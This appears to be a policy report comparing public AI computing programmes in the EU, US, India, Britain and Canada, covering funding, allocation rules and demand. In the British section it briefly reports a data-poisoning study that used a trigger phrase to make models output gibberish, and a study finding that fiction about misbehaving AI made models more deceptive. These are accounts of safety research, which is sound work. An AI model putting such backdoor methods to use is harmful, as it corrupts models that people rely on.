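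EuroHPC responds to these concerns in the same specifications. The exemption does not cover the underlying facility, which must prevent leaks and unauthorised access at the infrastructure level. User screening applies to all capacity, including any that a cloud company resells. A consortium that starts with a few large customers must present a "clear, proportionate, and time-bound strategy" for finding others. It should also plan to have a European-controlled set of cloud and AI software within four years of opening, and EuroHPC encourages the use of European chips in phase 2.

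The diversification strategy is the most direct of these answers to Open Future, but it is fairly weak. The requirement does not limit how much of the machine one customer may rent. Evaluators consider it alongside several other factors under "business model and market strategy", which is worth 10 of the 100 points in the quality score. Financial feasibility as a whole is worth 40 points, while the main criterion for European autonomy and technological sovereignty is worth 12. Evaluators may count commitments from large commercial customers in a bid's favour if the bidder has a plan to diversify. A consortium with a signed contract from an American cloud company could therefore score higher than one that hopes for European demand. The software deadline is also late, because only one year of the phase 1 payments would remain by then.

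The governance body may be a better safeguard than anything in the bid. It could refuse a contract with an American cloud company if the contract raised strategic concerns, because this would be an access agreement with an entity from outside the EU. But the governments on the body will also pay for the gigafactory and may be reluctant to turn away the customer that keeps it solvent.

Open Future's second objection is to the scale of the gigafactories. By paying for very large facilities before the demand exists, the EU is betting that European companies, researchers and public bodies will want to build AI that needs such facilities. If these users prefer smaller models, the gigafactories will depend on foreign customers for longer. EuroHPC argues that accepting foreign customers can make a facility viable early on, while European demand grows. That is a reasonable way to start, but the rules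 do little to ensure that the arrangement is temporary.

### The first bids

EuroHPC first set a single deadline of 12 November 2026 for both lots. Three weeks before that date, Economía Digital's *Europa amplía el plazo para las gigafactorías de IA* (2026) reported that no bids had arrived and that the deadline had moved to 3 December. The lack of bids at that point is only weak evidence of poor interest, because companies often submit large bids at the last moment.

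On 5 November EuroHPC JU postponed the bid deadline for the medium lot again, to 4 February 2027, and left the deadline for the large lot at 3 December. It said member states needed time to finish their budget procedures and commit their money. A bid is eligible only if the host country has formally promised its contribution, which the regulation required countries to do before the call opened. Companies that had already submitted a bid had to resubmit it. EuroHPC had planned to choose the winners in early 2027, so the first gigafactories could hardly open before the second half of 2028.

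It is not yet clear how many bids EuroHPC received for the large lot, but several groups had announced plans. *Five firms team up to bid for a Nordic-Baltic AI gigafactory* (Stan, 2026) described one of these, AI Gigafactory Northern, in November. Nokia, the telecoms operator Telia, the cloud companies Nscale and Verda, and Skeleton want to link sites in Oulu in Finland, Iru in Estonia and Valmiera in Latvia with a fourth in Sweden. Under the call, a gigafactory can span several countries if at least one site reaches 75,000 H100-equivalents. When only one site is full-sized, the EU divides its money among the sites in proportion to their chips. For example, a phase 1 site with 40,000 chips would receive €160 million of the €200 million for a large facility, and a partner site with 10,000 would receive €40 million.

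The Spanish bid's site is Móra la Nova, in Catalonia. Economía Digital's *La candidatura española para la gigafactoría europea de IA* (2026) listed the telecoms company Telefónica, the builder ACS, the bank Santander and the Catalan government among the bid's members. According to Segre's *Aprovada la venda del sòl per a la gigafactoria d'IA* (2026), the Catalan government approved the sale of more than 132,000 square metres of land about two weeks before the December deadline. Portugal's site is Sines, a deep-water port with good cable connections. The Portugal Brief's *Portugal Has Until 12 November to File Its Sines Bid* (2026) reported that Portugal would spend up to €200 million of public money on computing time there, and that EuroHPC would match it.

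Spain and Portugal also discussed working together, but Economía Digital's *España y Portugal, sin acuerdo para la gigafactoría europea de IA* (2026) reported in October that they had no agreement. They had committed €200 million for phase 1, enough to match the EU's payment for one large gigafactory. For phase 2, Spain had secured €50 million, while a large facility that drew the EU's maximum would need €800 million from its participating states.

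## How does the US National AI Research Resource share out computing time?

The National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) is a broker, so it depends on what others offer. Federal agencies, companies and non-profits contribute computing time, AI models, data and software, and the National Science Foundation (NSF) opens all of this to researchers and teachers.

### From the task force to the Operations Center

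NAIRR began with a federal task force, which Congress called for in 2020. In January 2023 the task force proposed a national resource that would cost $2.6 billion over six years. NSF started with a much smaller two-year pilot, which it launched in January 2024 with ten other agencies and nearly 25 companies and non-profits. According to Fierce Sensors' *NAIRR pilot gets $30M from Nvidia, $20M from Azure*, the organisers expected federal agencies and private donors to contribute roughly equal shares, each worth tens of millions of dollars.

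According to Government Executive's *The National Science Foundation is building out the government’s AI research infrastructure*, the pilot was due to end in January 2026, but NSF kept it going. The Trump administration backed the programme in its AI Action Plan of July 2025, and two months later NSF invited bids to run a permanent Operations Center. On 1 September 2026, NSF announced the winner, the San Diego Supercomputer Center, which will work with the Texas Advanced Computing Center.

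The award is worth $35 million over five years, or $7 million a year. According to *Strengthening America's AI Ecosystem* (Bruch, 2026), it pays for a national web portal, user support, training, and staff who coordinate the providers and connect their data, models and software. NSF's *Foundations for Operating the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource* (2025) rules out spending it on research projects, on buying or running the computers that researchers use, or on competitions to select and fund new resources. Money for new hardware has to come from other budgets. For example, the Texas centre is building a large computing facility for NSF under a separate programme, and the centre's director expects NAIRR users to rely on that facility.

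Teams from the pilot, separate from the Operations Center, still handle applications. The centre has a year to replace the pilot's website and submit a plan for taking over the rest of the pilot's work. NSF will review the centre's performance after two years and may renew the award for another five if it has the money.

### Where the computing comes from

The core of NAIRR is a set of federally funded supercomputers, most of them at universities. *Requesting Resources via the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) Pilot* (Michael and Middelkoop, 2025) lists the machines available in September 2025. Five systems had chips of the H100's generation, 1,360 in total, with 608 of them in the largest system, Vista in Texas. The list also included about 870 A100s, which are from the previous generation. By comparison, EuroHPC's JUPITER alone has about 24,000 advanced chips. NAIRR shares some of its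 1,360 newer chips with ACCESS, an older NSF programme that also gives out computing time.

The federal part of the catalogue includes some hardware that commercial clouds rarely offer. Argonne National Laboratory, a Department of Energy lab, lets researchers try AI chips from Cerebras, SambaNova, Graphcore and Groq, all of which work differently from GPUs.

Companies provide the rest. NVIDIA pledged $30 million at the launch, including $24 million of computing on its cloud service. Microsoft promised $20 million in Azure cloud credits and access to advanced models (*Broadening AI innovation*, 2024). Voltage Park, a smaller cloud company, later gave one million GPU-hours on H100s, according to NSF. That would keep 114 chips running for a year and cost about $3 million at $3 per GPU-hour.

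OpenAI and Anthropic contribute access to their models, which suits projects that need a model's answers but don't need direct access to chips. In one sample request, the operators of a public data service with about a million monthly users asked for $16,000 of access to OpenAI's GPT-4o, enough to answer users' queries for a year.

Each provider sets its own terms. Privacy and security arrangements vary by machine, and some resources are open to fewer kinds of user than NAIRR as a whole, according to NAIRR Pilot's *Frequently Asked Questions*. Applicants don't have to be US citizens unless a resource requires it. Some resources may leave the catalogue once projects have claimed everything the donor offered, according to Argonne Leadership Computing Facility's *NAIRR Program*.

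Donated computing also costs the government money. Many academics were unfamiliar with NVIDIA's cloud, so NSF gave the San Diego centre a grant to set up the system for research groups and monitor its performance, according to *San Diego Supercomputer Center Receives NSF Grant to Enable AI Research* (Bruch, 2024).

### How an application works

NAIRR had four main routes to computing time in September 2025. The "Start-Up" route is a short trial for new projects, and its name does not refer to start-up companies.

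| Route | Purpose | Application | Decision | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research | A full research project | Up to 3 pages | Within 3 months | Up to 12 months |
| Classroom | A university course or short training | Up to 3 pages | Similar to Research | Depends on the course |
| Start-Up | Testing code and measuring its speed on one resource | Online form, with an optional page | Within 2 weeks | Up to 3 months |
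| Deep Partnership | Close work with one company | Similar to Research | Set by each partnership | Set by each partnership |

Researchers and teachers can apply if they work in the United States for a university, a non-profit or a public body. Start-ups and small businesses normally qualify only if they have a federal grant. EuroHPC's Fast Lane, by contrast, is open to start-ups that have never received public money.

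An application for the research route is a request for machine time, so it is much shorter than a normal grant proposal. The applicants describe their scientific goal, the computing and storage they need, the help they want and the team's experience. Reviewers then consider six things:

- how well the project fits NAIRR's priorities;
- whether the team is ready to start and likely to make progress soon;
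- whether the method is feasible;
- whether the project needs NAIRR's resources;
- the team's knowledge and experience;
- whether the estimate of computing time makes sense.

NSF has changed the priorities since the pilot began. The 2024 list named fields such as cancer treatment, farming, climate and AI safety. By September 2025, NSF had replaced it with a shorter list that included automating science, combining AI with simulations, building open-source tools, and making AI more interpretable and secure. A climate project can still apply, but it now gets lower priority unless it fits one of these headings.

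The estimate of computing time is often a weak point in applications. Michael and Middelkoop praise one request for 200 training runs, split between GPUs and another type of AI chip. The team had already published a similar experiment in which a single run took about 500 GPU-hours, so half of the runs would take 50,000 GPU-hours. That is equivalent to fewer than six GPUs running day and night for a year. They criticise another team's request for 72,000 GPU-hours on Lonestar6, a supercomputer in Texas. The applicants mentioned earlier experiments that took between 500 and 2,000 GPU-hours each, but they didn't show how these added up to the total. Their request would have taken up all 48 of Lonestar6's available GPUs for two months.

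Suppose the first team applies on 10 March. Teams can apply at any time of year, and reviewers take up each month's batch on the 15th. At least two of them read each proposal. A committee with a representative from every provider then matches the successful projects with machines. It can offer a team a different machine or fewer hours than the team requested. Applicants who want only government-funded machines can ask to keep their proposals hidden from the companies. The team should have an answer by about the middle of June, and getting onto the machine takes another one to three weeks.

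The researchers must share their results openly and submit brief progress reports and a final report. NSF publishes the lead researcher's name and institution, a summary of the project, and the resources it received. The award includes no cash, so the team needs another source of money for salaries.

NAIRR sets no upper limit on requests, and awards vary widely. One sample application is for 3,000 GPU-hours, for the final projects of a class of 150 students. NVIDIA's awards start at four of its servers for a month, according to AINAUTEN's *NAIRR Science Program Reshapes Scientific Research, Powered by NVIDIA AI Infrastructure*, a brief summary of a company post. With eight chips in each server, that is about 23,000 GPU-hours. UCF's *New NAIRR Deep Partnership Opportunity with Microsoft Azure* (2025) advertised cloud credits of up to $3.5 million each for up to three "grand challenge" projects.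 At three dollars per GPU-hour, $3.5 million would buy nearly 1.2 million GPU-hours, more than Voltage Park's 114 chips could provide in a year.

### Use and unmet demand

The pilot has roughly doubled its reach in a year. NSF counted over 400 research teams in September 2025 and over 800 research projects a year later. The San Diego centre's figure is higher, at about 900, because it includes educators as well as research teams. They come from all 50 states.

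These totals are a poor measure of how much computing people received, because a class with a few thousand GPU-hours counts as much as a laboratory with millions of dollars in credits. Like EuroHPC's, they also leave out applicants who got nothing. Even a count of rejections would understate the shortage, because NAIRR's rules allow the committee to approve a good project but move it to another machine, or cut its hours, when the requested machine is full.

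Sourwine, who covered a session on NAIRR at EDUCAUSE, a conference on technology in higher education, reported that a shortage of GPUs was holding back both experienced users and researchers new to AI. The portal's operators had responded by offering GPU time in tiers and browser-based tools. This helps newcomers start small and keeps them from occupying machines they don't need, but it doesn't increase the number of GPUs.

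The advertised waiting time has also grown. According to Argonne's notice for the call that opened in May 2024, teams would get a decision by the end of the month in which they applied. The pilot's own guidance later gave the end of the following month, and by September 2025 applicants could wait up to three months. Matching projects to a longer list of resources may account for part of the increase, so the increase is only a rough guide to demand.

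### Dependence on donors and yearly budgets

NVIDIA and Microsoft pledged a combined $50 million at launch, more than the Operations Center will receive in five years. The companies value their gifts at their own prices, so the gifts probably cost them less than that. Still, the pilot would have been much smaller without the gifts, and the companies can stop giving. In September 2025, NVIDIA's, Amazon's and Google's cloud services, three of the six in the catalogue, were "on pause". Microsoft's call for large projects has since closed, and the company tells researchers to wait for further opportunities.

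This makes it hard to plan. Winners of Microsoft's $3.5 million awards had to use their credits by 15 June 2026, less than ten months after the call appeared. A doctoral project takes several years, and if the student builds it around one company's cloud and the credits run out, someone has to move the data and code to another system and probably join another queue. Donors also gain some influence over which research goes ahead, most directly in the Deep Partnerships.

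Jay Obernolte, the Republican congressman who sponsors the bill to make NAIRR permanent, worries that advanced research "might only be done behind closed doors by large companies", according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). This is awkward for NAIRR's supporters because several of the companies he could have had in mind are NAIRR donors.

NSF replies that partnership gives academics access to technology that is changing quickly. This is a good argument for access to the newest models, which a university could not build and a federal supercomputer could not replace. It also holds for short projects, since a team that needs a few thousand hours this spring loses little if the donor leaves next year. For long-term research, the better answer is that the federal machines remain when a company withdraws. The strength of that answer depends on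 how many chips the government pays for, and the Operations Center's award adds none.

Public money is not entirely secure either. Congress sets NSF's budget each year, and continued funding for the Operations Center depends on its performance, the programme's priorities and the money available. Since April 2025 NSF has terminated many research grants that the administration considered too focused on diversity, including some on detecting deepfakes and other AI topics, according to Government Executive. A team that loses its grant can effectively lose its place even if NAIRR's machines keep running, because it must pay its own staff.

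However, the programme has proved fairly durable. It started under President Biden, won the support of the Trump administration and continued past its original end date. A five-year agreement with two established supercomputer centres gives it more stability than a two-year pilot had. The agreement makes a portal and a support desk likely in 2030, but it doesn't settle how much computing they will be able to offer.

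### The CREATE AI Act

The CREATE AI Act would put NAIRR into law. Its supporters first introduced it in the House in 2023, and the House Science Committee approved a version in September 2024 (Axios, 2024), but it did not become law. Obernolte and Don Beyer, a Democrat, reintroduced it in March 2025. According to Nextgov/FCW's *New bill would codify an AI resource piloted under Biden* (2025), the new version invited private companies to help cover the cost.

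On 25 June 2026 the House Science Committee approved the bill by 29 votes to 0, after adding a requirement that NAIRR's resources work together. LegiScan's *US HB2385* (2025) showed no further action by early September. Two Republican and two Democratic senators had introduced a Senate version in April, and AIP's *Creating Resources for Every American To Experiment with Artificial Intelligence* (2026) listed no progress on it by June. If the two chambers do not pass the same text before the current Congress ends in early January 2027, the sponsors will have to reintroduce their bills.

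The U.S. Senate's *CREATE AI Act* (2026) would give NSF a year to establish NAIRR formally, with a management office inside the agency and an annual public report. Most of the bill's rules on who may apply match the pilot's. The office could charge some users and keep the fees to spend on the programme, but it would have to offer a free tier and make research NAIRR's main purpose. The House bill, as ExecutiveGov (2025) described it before the committee's changes, would also create a steering group under the White House's science office.

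NAIRR has so far continued without a law because NSF extended the pilot and funded the Operations Center under its existing powers. When the House bill returned in 2025, FedScoop had written that NAIRR needed legislation to continue. A law would make it harder for a future NSF director to drop the programme, but it would do less to increase the supply of chips. The Senate bill authorises no specific sum and relies on contributions from agencies, states and companies, much as the pilot does now. Even if it passed, Congress would still have to decide each year how much to spend.

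### The Genesis Mission

The Department of Energy directs computing power to science differently, through the Genesis Mission, which President Trump launched by executive order in November 2025. The order required the department to connect the national laboratories' supercomputers and scientific data in a single platform, and to list at least 20 scientific and technological challenges for the mission to address.

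NAIRR researchers choose their own questions and then apply for computing time, whereas the Genesis Mission directs computing and people towards problems the government has chosen. A linguist who wants to train a model on a little-known language can apply to NAIRR, but has no obvious way to join a programme built around problems such as fusion energy. The Genesis Mission's approach makes more sense for work that needs a large machine for a long time, because one decision can commit the computing, data and staff together. NAIRR applicants have to find each of these separately, and its reviewers have to share resources among hundreds of small projects.

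NAIRR and the Genesis Mission overlap. The Department of Energy contributes to NAIRR through Argonne, and Ashley Atkins, deputy director of the NAIRR Operations Center, told Bruch that the centre is aligned with the Genesis Mission because it gives the wider research community access to computing, data and training.

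## How does India's AI mission buy and ration GPU time?

India's programme, like NAIRR, gets chips from companies, but it pays for them instead of relying on donations. The Indian cabinet approved the IndiaAI Mission in March 2024 with a budget of Rs 103.7 billion (roughly $1.1 billion) over five years. Approved users rent chips at set rates from cloud providers on an official list, and the government subsidises the bill.

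### How bidding sets the rate

The Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology (MeitY) invited cloud companies to apply to join the list in August 2024. Each had to offer 1,000 AI chips. In the tender document, which NDTV quoted, the government said it was not promising to buy anything. It would pay only the approved subsidy on the time people used, so providers would earn nothing from the mission for idle chips.

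Ten of the 19 applicants passed a technical review, and MeitY opened their price bids in January 2025. For each type of chip, the lowest bidder joined the list first, and the others could join only if they matched its price (MeitY, *Union Minister of Electronics & IT, Railways and I&B announces major initiatives*, 2025). A listing lasts three years, with an option for a fourth.

Some companies refused to match the lowest bids, including resellers of Amazon's cloud, which did not accept the lowest bid for H100s, according to CIO Insider. The ten bidders had proposed 18,693 chips, but MeitY's *Democratization of AI Infrastructure* (2025) listed only 14,517 on offer at the lowest-bid rates that March. Yotta alone had 9,216 chips.

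MeitY invites new bids every quarter. Bids must match or undercut the current rate, so the listed price of a chip can fall but not rise. The table gives on-demand prices in rupees per chip per hour. The 2026 rates come from IndiaAI's *Ready Reckoner for Compute Users*.

| Chip | Lowest bid, January 2025 | Rate, March 2026 | User pays after a 40% subsidy |
|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA L4 | 50 | 45 | 27 |
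| Intel Gaudi 2 | 64 | 58 | 35 |
| NVIDIA A100 (80 GB) | 151 | 136 | 82 |
| NVIDIA H200, in a server of eight | 141 | 141 | 84 |
| NVIDIA H100, in a server of eight | 170 | 153 | 92 |
| NVIDIA B200 | Not listed | 323 | 194 |
| NVIDIA A100 (40 GB), in a server of eight | 415 | 397 | 238 |

The 40 GB A100 in the last row is the oldest design in the table, yet it costs more than a B200, which is two generations newer. The winning bid for the A100 server came from a reseller of Amazon's cloud and was only 11% below the market price, probably because few companies competed for it. Users who choose a server by its name can easily overpay.

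### What a user pays

The first round of bidding produced an average rate of Rs 115.85 per GPU-hour, according to MeitY's *Fund of Funds to Support Development of AI Infrastructure* (2025). The government pays up to 40% of the cost for eligible users, so they pay as little as Rs 69.5 (115.85 × 0.6). The official subsidised rate is now Rs 65, which would follow if the average rate had fallen to about Rs 108. That is plausible after several more rounds of bidding.

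*Democratising AI in India* (2026), from the government's press office, PIB, puts Rs 65 at nearly one third of the global average cost. Most of that saving comes from the bidding. MeitY reported that the first rates averaged 42% below market prices, which implies a market price of about Rs 200. Bidding therefore cut the price by about Rs 84, and the subsidy cut it by another Rs 46. But the comparison uses published prices, and large customers can often negotiate lower ones.

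Rs 65 is also an average across strong and weak chips. An hour on an H100, rented on demand in a server of eight, costs the user about Rs 92, or roughly a dollar. Most EuroHPC users and all NAIRR researchers pay nothing for the same hour. India's charge discourages people from asking for more than they need, but it also shuts out researchers with good ideas but no budget.

### 38,000 chips that the government does not own

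Ministers often say that the mission has "onboarded" more than 38,000 GPUs, which means only that companies have offered the chips through the mission's portal. The chips may not be running yet. In June 2025, providers had installed about 17,300 of the 34,333 GPUs the mission had approved, according to Outlook Business' *Over 17,000 GPUs successfully installed Under Govt's IndiaAI Mission*.

The government has ordered one machine of its own, with a planned speed of about 1.1 exaflops (1.1 × 10¹⁸ operations a second), for a state data centre in Delhi. Depending on the number format, that could equal about 1,100 H100s, a small fraction of the providers' chips.

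The providers bear the cost when chips age or sit idle. By October 2026, idle chips had become a problem. A senior official told Business Standard, in *Successful GPU bidders likely to offer compute capacity to global firms* (2026), that there was "not enough uptake of GPUs in India right now". The government was likely to encourage providers to sell GPU time worldwide at commercial rates.

The government has also changed the terms for the latest round, which will add 10,000 GPUs. It will buy five years of GPU time from the winning bidders and allocate it as people apply. It will be an anchor customer, like the EU at its gigafactories, and will pay even for hours that nobody requests.

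Ten thousand chips running for five years supply 438 million GPU-hours. Buying all those hours at Rs 168 each, the rate an official quoted for AMD's MI300X, would cost Rs 73.6 billion, or 71% of the mission's total budget. At Rs 57, the rate for Intel's much weaker Gaudi 2, it would cost Rs 25 billion. The contracts would also outlast the mission's current budget, which covers five years from 2024. So the government will have to buy time mostly on cheap chips, buy only some of the hours or find more money.

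### The deal for model builders

Teams that want to build foundation models, the large general-purpose models that others adapt, apply through a separate call that MeitY opened in January 2025. They must train on Indian data. MeitY assesses each team, its technical plan, timetable and budget, and the likely uses of its model. It then releases support as teams reach agreed milestones. More than 500 proposals had arrived by February 2026, and the government had accepted 20 by August. The winners keep the rights to their models. Among the winners are the start-up Sarvam AI and BharatGen, a group led by the Indian Institute of Technology Bombay.

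Published accounts conflict on how much these teams pay for computing. According to Outlook Business' *Govt Offers 100% Subsidy under IndiaAI Mission to Start-ups*, which relays a Moneycontrol report, the government covers the full cost of training a foundation model and 40% of the cost of other work. Yet the same article lists a subsidy of Rs 987 million for Sarvam on a project costing Rs 2.47 billion, which is about 40%. An official PIB backgrounder puts support at up to 25% of computing costs, through a mix of grants and equity.

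Equity may explain the difference between the 40% and 100% subsidy figures. The government was set to take 1–2% of Sarvam through convertible instruments (funding that later turns into shares) linked to its subsidised computing, according to Free Press Journal's *Centre May Take 1-2% Stake In AI Startup Sarvam*. Investors valued the company at $1.5 billion, so the stake would be worth $15–30 million. The subsidy left 60% of Sarvam's computing bill uncovered, or about $16 million. These amounts are consistent with the government paying the whole bill, 40% as a subsidy and the rest as an investment. If so, the term "full subsidy" is misleading, and the 25% figure remains unexplained.

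### An application on the portal

Everyone else applies through IndiaAI's compute portal. Applicants log in with a government digital identity, such as DigiLocker, and upload documents showing that they qualify. Researchers can qualify with 150 citations, a paper in a sufficiently prominent AI journal, or an h-index of at least 5 (five papers with at least five citations each). For companies, the criteria include official recognition as a start-up, experience in AI, and either Rs 5 million in yearly revenue or Rs 10 million in funding. Students and government bodies have separate criteria.

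After an official verifies the documents, the applicant submits a project proposal with a technical plan, the expected impact and an estimated bill. The portal automatically approves requests for fewer than 5,000 GPU-hours (the equivalent of running an eight-GPU server for 26 days). A committee reviews larger requests once a month. It takes applications from the 1st to the 25th and publishes the approved list on the 10th of the following month, or the next working day.

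Suppose a start-up in Pune wants 20,000 GPU-hours on H100s to adapt a speech model to Marathi. At Rs 153 an hour, this costs Rs 3.06 million. The mission's 40% subsidy covers Rs 1.22 million, and the start-up pays the remaining Rs 1.84 million, or about $20,000. If the founders apply on 20 September 2026, the answer is due on Monday 12 October. If they miss the cut-off by a day, they wait until 10 November. Approval lapses after 30 days unless they start using the chips, so they need their data and their share of the money ready.

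The 5,000-hour threshold lets small users start quickly, but it is a tenth of the limit on EuroHPC's Fast Lane. India's committee decides faster than NAIRR reviews research projects.

### How much people have used

The best recent totals come from answers to parliament and count approvals, which may differ from use. By March 2026 the mission had approved 190 projects, according to IANS (2026). Government bodies ran 78 of them, start-ups and small firms 76, and academics and researchers 27. By August the total was 237 projects with 9.3 million GPU-hours, according to the news agency ANI's *Govt Backs 20 Indigenous AI Models, Approves 237 Compute Projects* (2026). The portal listed 197 end users in mid-2026.

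The average project therefore received about 39,000 GPU-hours. All 9.3 million hours together would keep the 38,000 onboarded chips busy for only ten days.

That total almost certainly leaves out some of the model builders. Sarvam's award was for 4,096 H100s from Yotta. At the listed rate for a six-month booking, the project's Rs 2.47 billion would buy nearly 18 million GPU-hours, which is about twice the official total for all projects and enough to run those 4,096 chips for almost exactly six months.

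The subsidy figures suggest the same thing. IndiaAI's *Number of Our Users*, which is meant to list each award with its chips, provider and cost, showed Rs 13.3 billion of subsidy in May 2026. That would be more than Rs 1,400 for each of the 9.3 million hours, nine times the full hourly price of an H100. A 40% subsidy on 9.3 million H100 hours would cost about Rs 570 million, or 4% of the total. If the 9.3 million hours cover all the ordinary projects, the selected model builders hold nearly all of the subsidy.

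In mid-2025, Sarvam's Rs 987 million made up 88% of the subsidy the mission had given out. The government then chose eight more teams, including BharatGen, as Aryan reported in *Govt picks 8 more startups to build indigenous LLMs, sectoral SLMs*. If Sarvam received no more after mid-2025, its share had fallen to about 7% by May 2026.

The mission has promised the Rs 13.3 billion but may have paid out far less. The government had given it only Rs 4 billion for all its work by February 2026, according to the website veda.ng.

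### Will cheap chips close the gap?

Several people interviewed for Singh's *India's AI compute race* (Business Standard, June 2026) doubted that cheap GPU time would be enough for India to catch up with the leading AI countries. Omprakash Subbarao, who heads a research and development arm of the Indian Institute of Science, argued that India also lacks training text in its own languages and researchers who can design new kinds of model. He added that many of the mission's chips are better at running models than at training advanced ones. Kanishk Agrawal of Judge Group India, an IT company, pointed out that global cloud companies also provide software tools and technical support.

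Other complaints were about reliability. Abhijeet Kate, a cloud consultant, said a seven-day limit on leases puts longer training runs at risk. The limit can't apply to everyone, because the price list has rates for six and twelve months and Sarvam's award looks like a six-month booking. But a small company that must renew every week can't promise its customers a fixed price. Subbarao wanted multi-year commitments for model builders and service guarantees that researchers could plan around.

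In *Why India's AI mission is funding the wrong half*, Sahdev (2026) notes that computing takes more than 40% of the budget and argues that the money should go to data because chips get cheaper without any help. This assumes that the government owns chips that lose their value, but for the most part it doesn't own them. Sahdev's objection applies much better to the new five-year purchases.

Two weeks after officials complained of weak demand, Business Standard's *Artificial intelligence's next big bottleneck in India is a very small chip* (2026) described companies waiting three to six months for GPUs. Juspay, a payments company, had the money but could not get enough chips. Both accounts can be true because many of these companies wanted to buy chips or secure capacity for years, while the mission offers subsidised time for approved projects. Kate told Singh that more than 60% of the start-ups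 asking for access wanted to run models for customers, which requires chips every day for as long as the product exists.

The people Singh interviewed also disagreed about who should get the best chips. Subbarao thought a first-come, first-served system favours institutions with staff who write proposals. He would give researchers working on Indian languages and AI safety a basic allowance with little paperwork, and let start-ups qualify for more by showing results. Hari Balaji of the consultancy EY India wanted to concentrate the chips on a few strong teams, because the most advanced models benefit from scale.

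In practice the mission has done something close to what Balaji suggests, and this has drawn criticism. Sridharan and Venkatanarayanan object in *India Wants AI Champions, Where is Its AI Industry?* that the government is backing chosen companies without building the wider industry those companies need. They wrote in November 2026, after Sarvam launched a service selling access to Chinese open-weight models. Many Indians asked why a company with public support for building Indian models was selling access to Chinese ones.

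S. Krishnan, the ministry's top civil servant, replied that the government had found no misuse of its support, according to webindia123's *Sarvam did not misuse IndiaAI Mission support over Chinese model row* (2026). He said the government had paid for Indian models, including one with 105 billion parameters, and was now backing Sarvam's work on a much larger one, but that AI companies also need revenue. In the same article, Sarvam's co-founder Pratyush Kumar said the new service runs on chips the company had obtained privately. Krishnan's finding rests partly on what Sarvam told the ministry. Even if the two sets of chips are entirely separate, public funding for training leaves a company more of its own money to spend elsewhere.

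The government answers the wider criticism by saying that chips are only one part of the mission. By February 2026 its AIKosh platform offered 7,541 datasets and 273 models, and the mission plans to support 500 doctoral students. The government also cites the models that Sarvam, BharatGen and others have released. These show that subsidised GPU time can produce working models, though Sarvam and its peers might have built some of them anyway with investors' money.

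## What do the British, Canadian and Californian programmes do differently?

Britain guarantees supercomputer time to a government institute that tests AI for dangerous abilities. Canada splits its money between public machines, private data centres and companies' cloud bills. California passed a law to plan a public cloud but has not funded the work.

### Britain's reserved hours

Britain's AI Research Resource (AIRR) started with two machines. Isambard-AI, at the University of Bristol, has 5,448 NVIDIA chips of the H100's generation, which could supply about 48 million GPU-hours a year if they all ran constantly. Dawn, at the University of Cambridge, had 1,024 Intel chips. The UK government's *AI Research Resource* page now lists another Cambridge machine, Zenith, in place of Dawn. In its *UK Compute Roadmap* (2025), the government promises more than £1 billion to make AIRR twenty times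 larger by 2030, partly with cloud capacity.

UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the main public funder of research, runs the usual routes to public computing time. The table combines the terms in Isambard's *Apply via time awarded by UKRI* with information from two UKRI notices that Startup Networks reposted.

| Route | Who may apply | GPU-hours | Time to use them | When |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gateway | Researchers in UK universities, companies and other organisations | Up to 10,000 | 3 months | Any time |
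| Rapid Access | Small and medium-sized UK organisations | Up to 20,000 | 3 months | Any time |
| Innovator | UK researchers from any sector | 50,000 to 150,000 | 6 months | Call closed in January 2026 |
| AI for Science | UK researchers in priority fields | 200,000 to 1,000,000 | 6 months | During calls |
| AI Open Access | Anyone working in priority fields | 50,000 to 1,400,000 | 6 or 12 months | Call closed in July 2026 |

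Awards include no cash, and the UK government requires projects to take place in the UK and aim to benefit the country. The largest awards must also fit the government's AI for Science priorities, even under the route called "Open Access". These priorities include nuclear fusion, materials, medical research and quantum technology. The last one listed, "AI-driven research and scientific discovery", is broad enough to cover much other work.

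This steering is deliberate. According to the roadmap, Britain's older allocation systems were slow and gave more weight to keeping machines full than to results. Two of its principles for AIRR are "big bets over small wins" and "inclusivity, but not equality". AIRR can still admit many small users. Alam (2026) counted about 900 projects on its main portal between July 2025 and March 2026. If each had received Gateway's 10,000 hours, they would have used 9 million hours in total, less than a fifth of Isambard-AI's yearly supply.

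Two government bodies allocate hours outside these routes and choose their own users. One is Sovereign AI, a £500 million fund that invests in British start-ups. Each company it backs can get up to 1 million GPU-hours on Isambard-AI, according to the University of Bristol's *Isambard-AI supercomputer powers £500m UK Sovereign AI fund*. That is about 2% of the machine's annual capacity. The UK government (2025) published an early Sovereign AI call for researchers before the machine was fully running. The call's four priority areas included defence and national security, work that CERN's founding treaty would forbid.

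The other body is the AI Security Institute, which studies the risks of advanced AI for the government. The roadmap guarantees it "dedicated" capacity to evaluate models, red-team them (attack them to find weaknesses) and analyse risks from the most advanced systems. But the roadmap doesn't specify hours or a share of the machine, so outsiders can't tell how much of AIRR the institute gets.

One project that ran on Isambard-AI, according to the University of Bristol's *Stories from a sovereign AI supercomputer*, is a published study of data poisoning that the institute carried out with Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute. The researchers added harmful documents to a model's training text so that the model would produce gibberish whenever a certain phrase appeared. About 250 documents were enough, whether the model had 600 million parameters or 13 billion. This was worrying because many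 people had assumed that an attacker would need to control a fixed percentage of the text, which is much harder for a large model.

That study gives a rough idea of how much computing such work takes. Training a model with 13 billion parameters on 20 tokens of text per parameter takes about 2 × 10²² operations, or 14,000 GPU-hours on H100s. A Gateway award wouldn't cover one such run, and the study required training many models to compare them. A university team could apply for a larger award, but it would have to wait for a call and compete with projects in fusion and medicine.

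Reserved time also lets the institute run experiments without asking an AI company for chips. It helps less with testing the companies' best models, because developers keep the weights private and run the models on their own or rented chips. The institute needs their cooperation however many GPU-hours it has. Reserved time is most useful for work on open-weight models and for experiments in which the researchers train the model themselves.

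Safety researchers outside government have also used Isambard-AI. Geodesic Research built language models from scratch, adding invented news, research articles and fiction about AI to their training text. Stories about badly behaved AI made the models more deceptive and power-seeking, while stories about well-behaved AI had the opposite effect, even when they made up only 0.1% of the text. According to the university, OpenAI has since used Geodesic's datasets in its own experiments. Public machines can therefore support safety research outside a safety institute's reserved share, but researchers must then win computing time in a competition.

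### Canada's three pots of money

Canada set aside C$2 billion for AI computing in its 2024 budget. According to the OECD, the government allotted up to C$1 billion to public machines and up to C$700 million to private data centres. The remaining C$300 million went to the AI Compute Access Fund, which helps smaller companies pay for computing.

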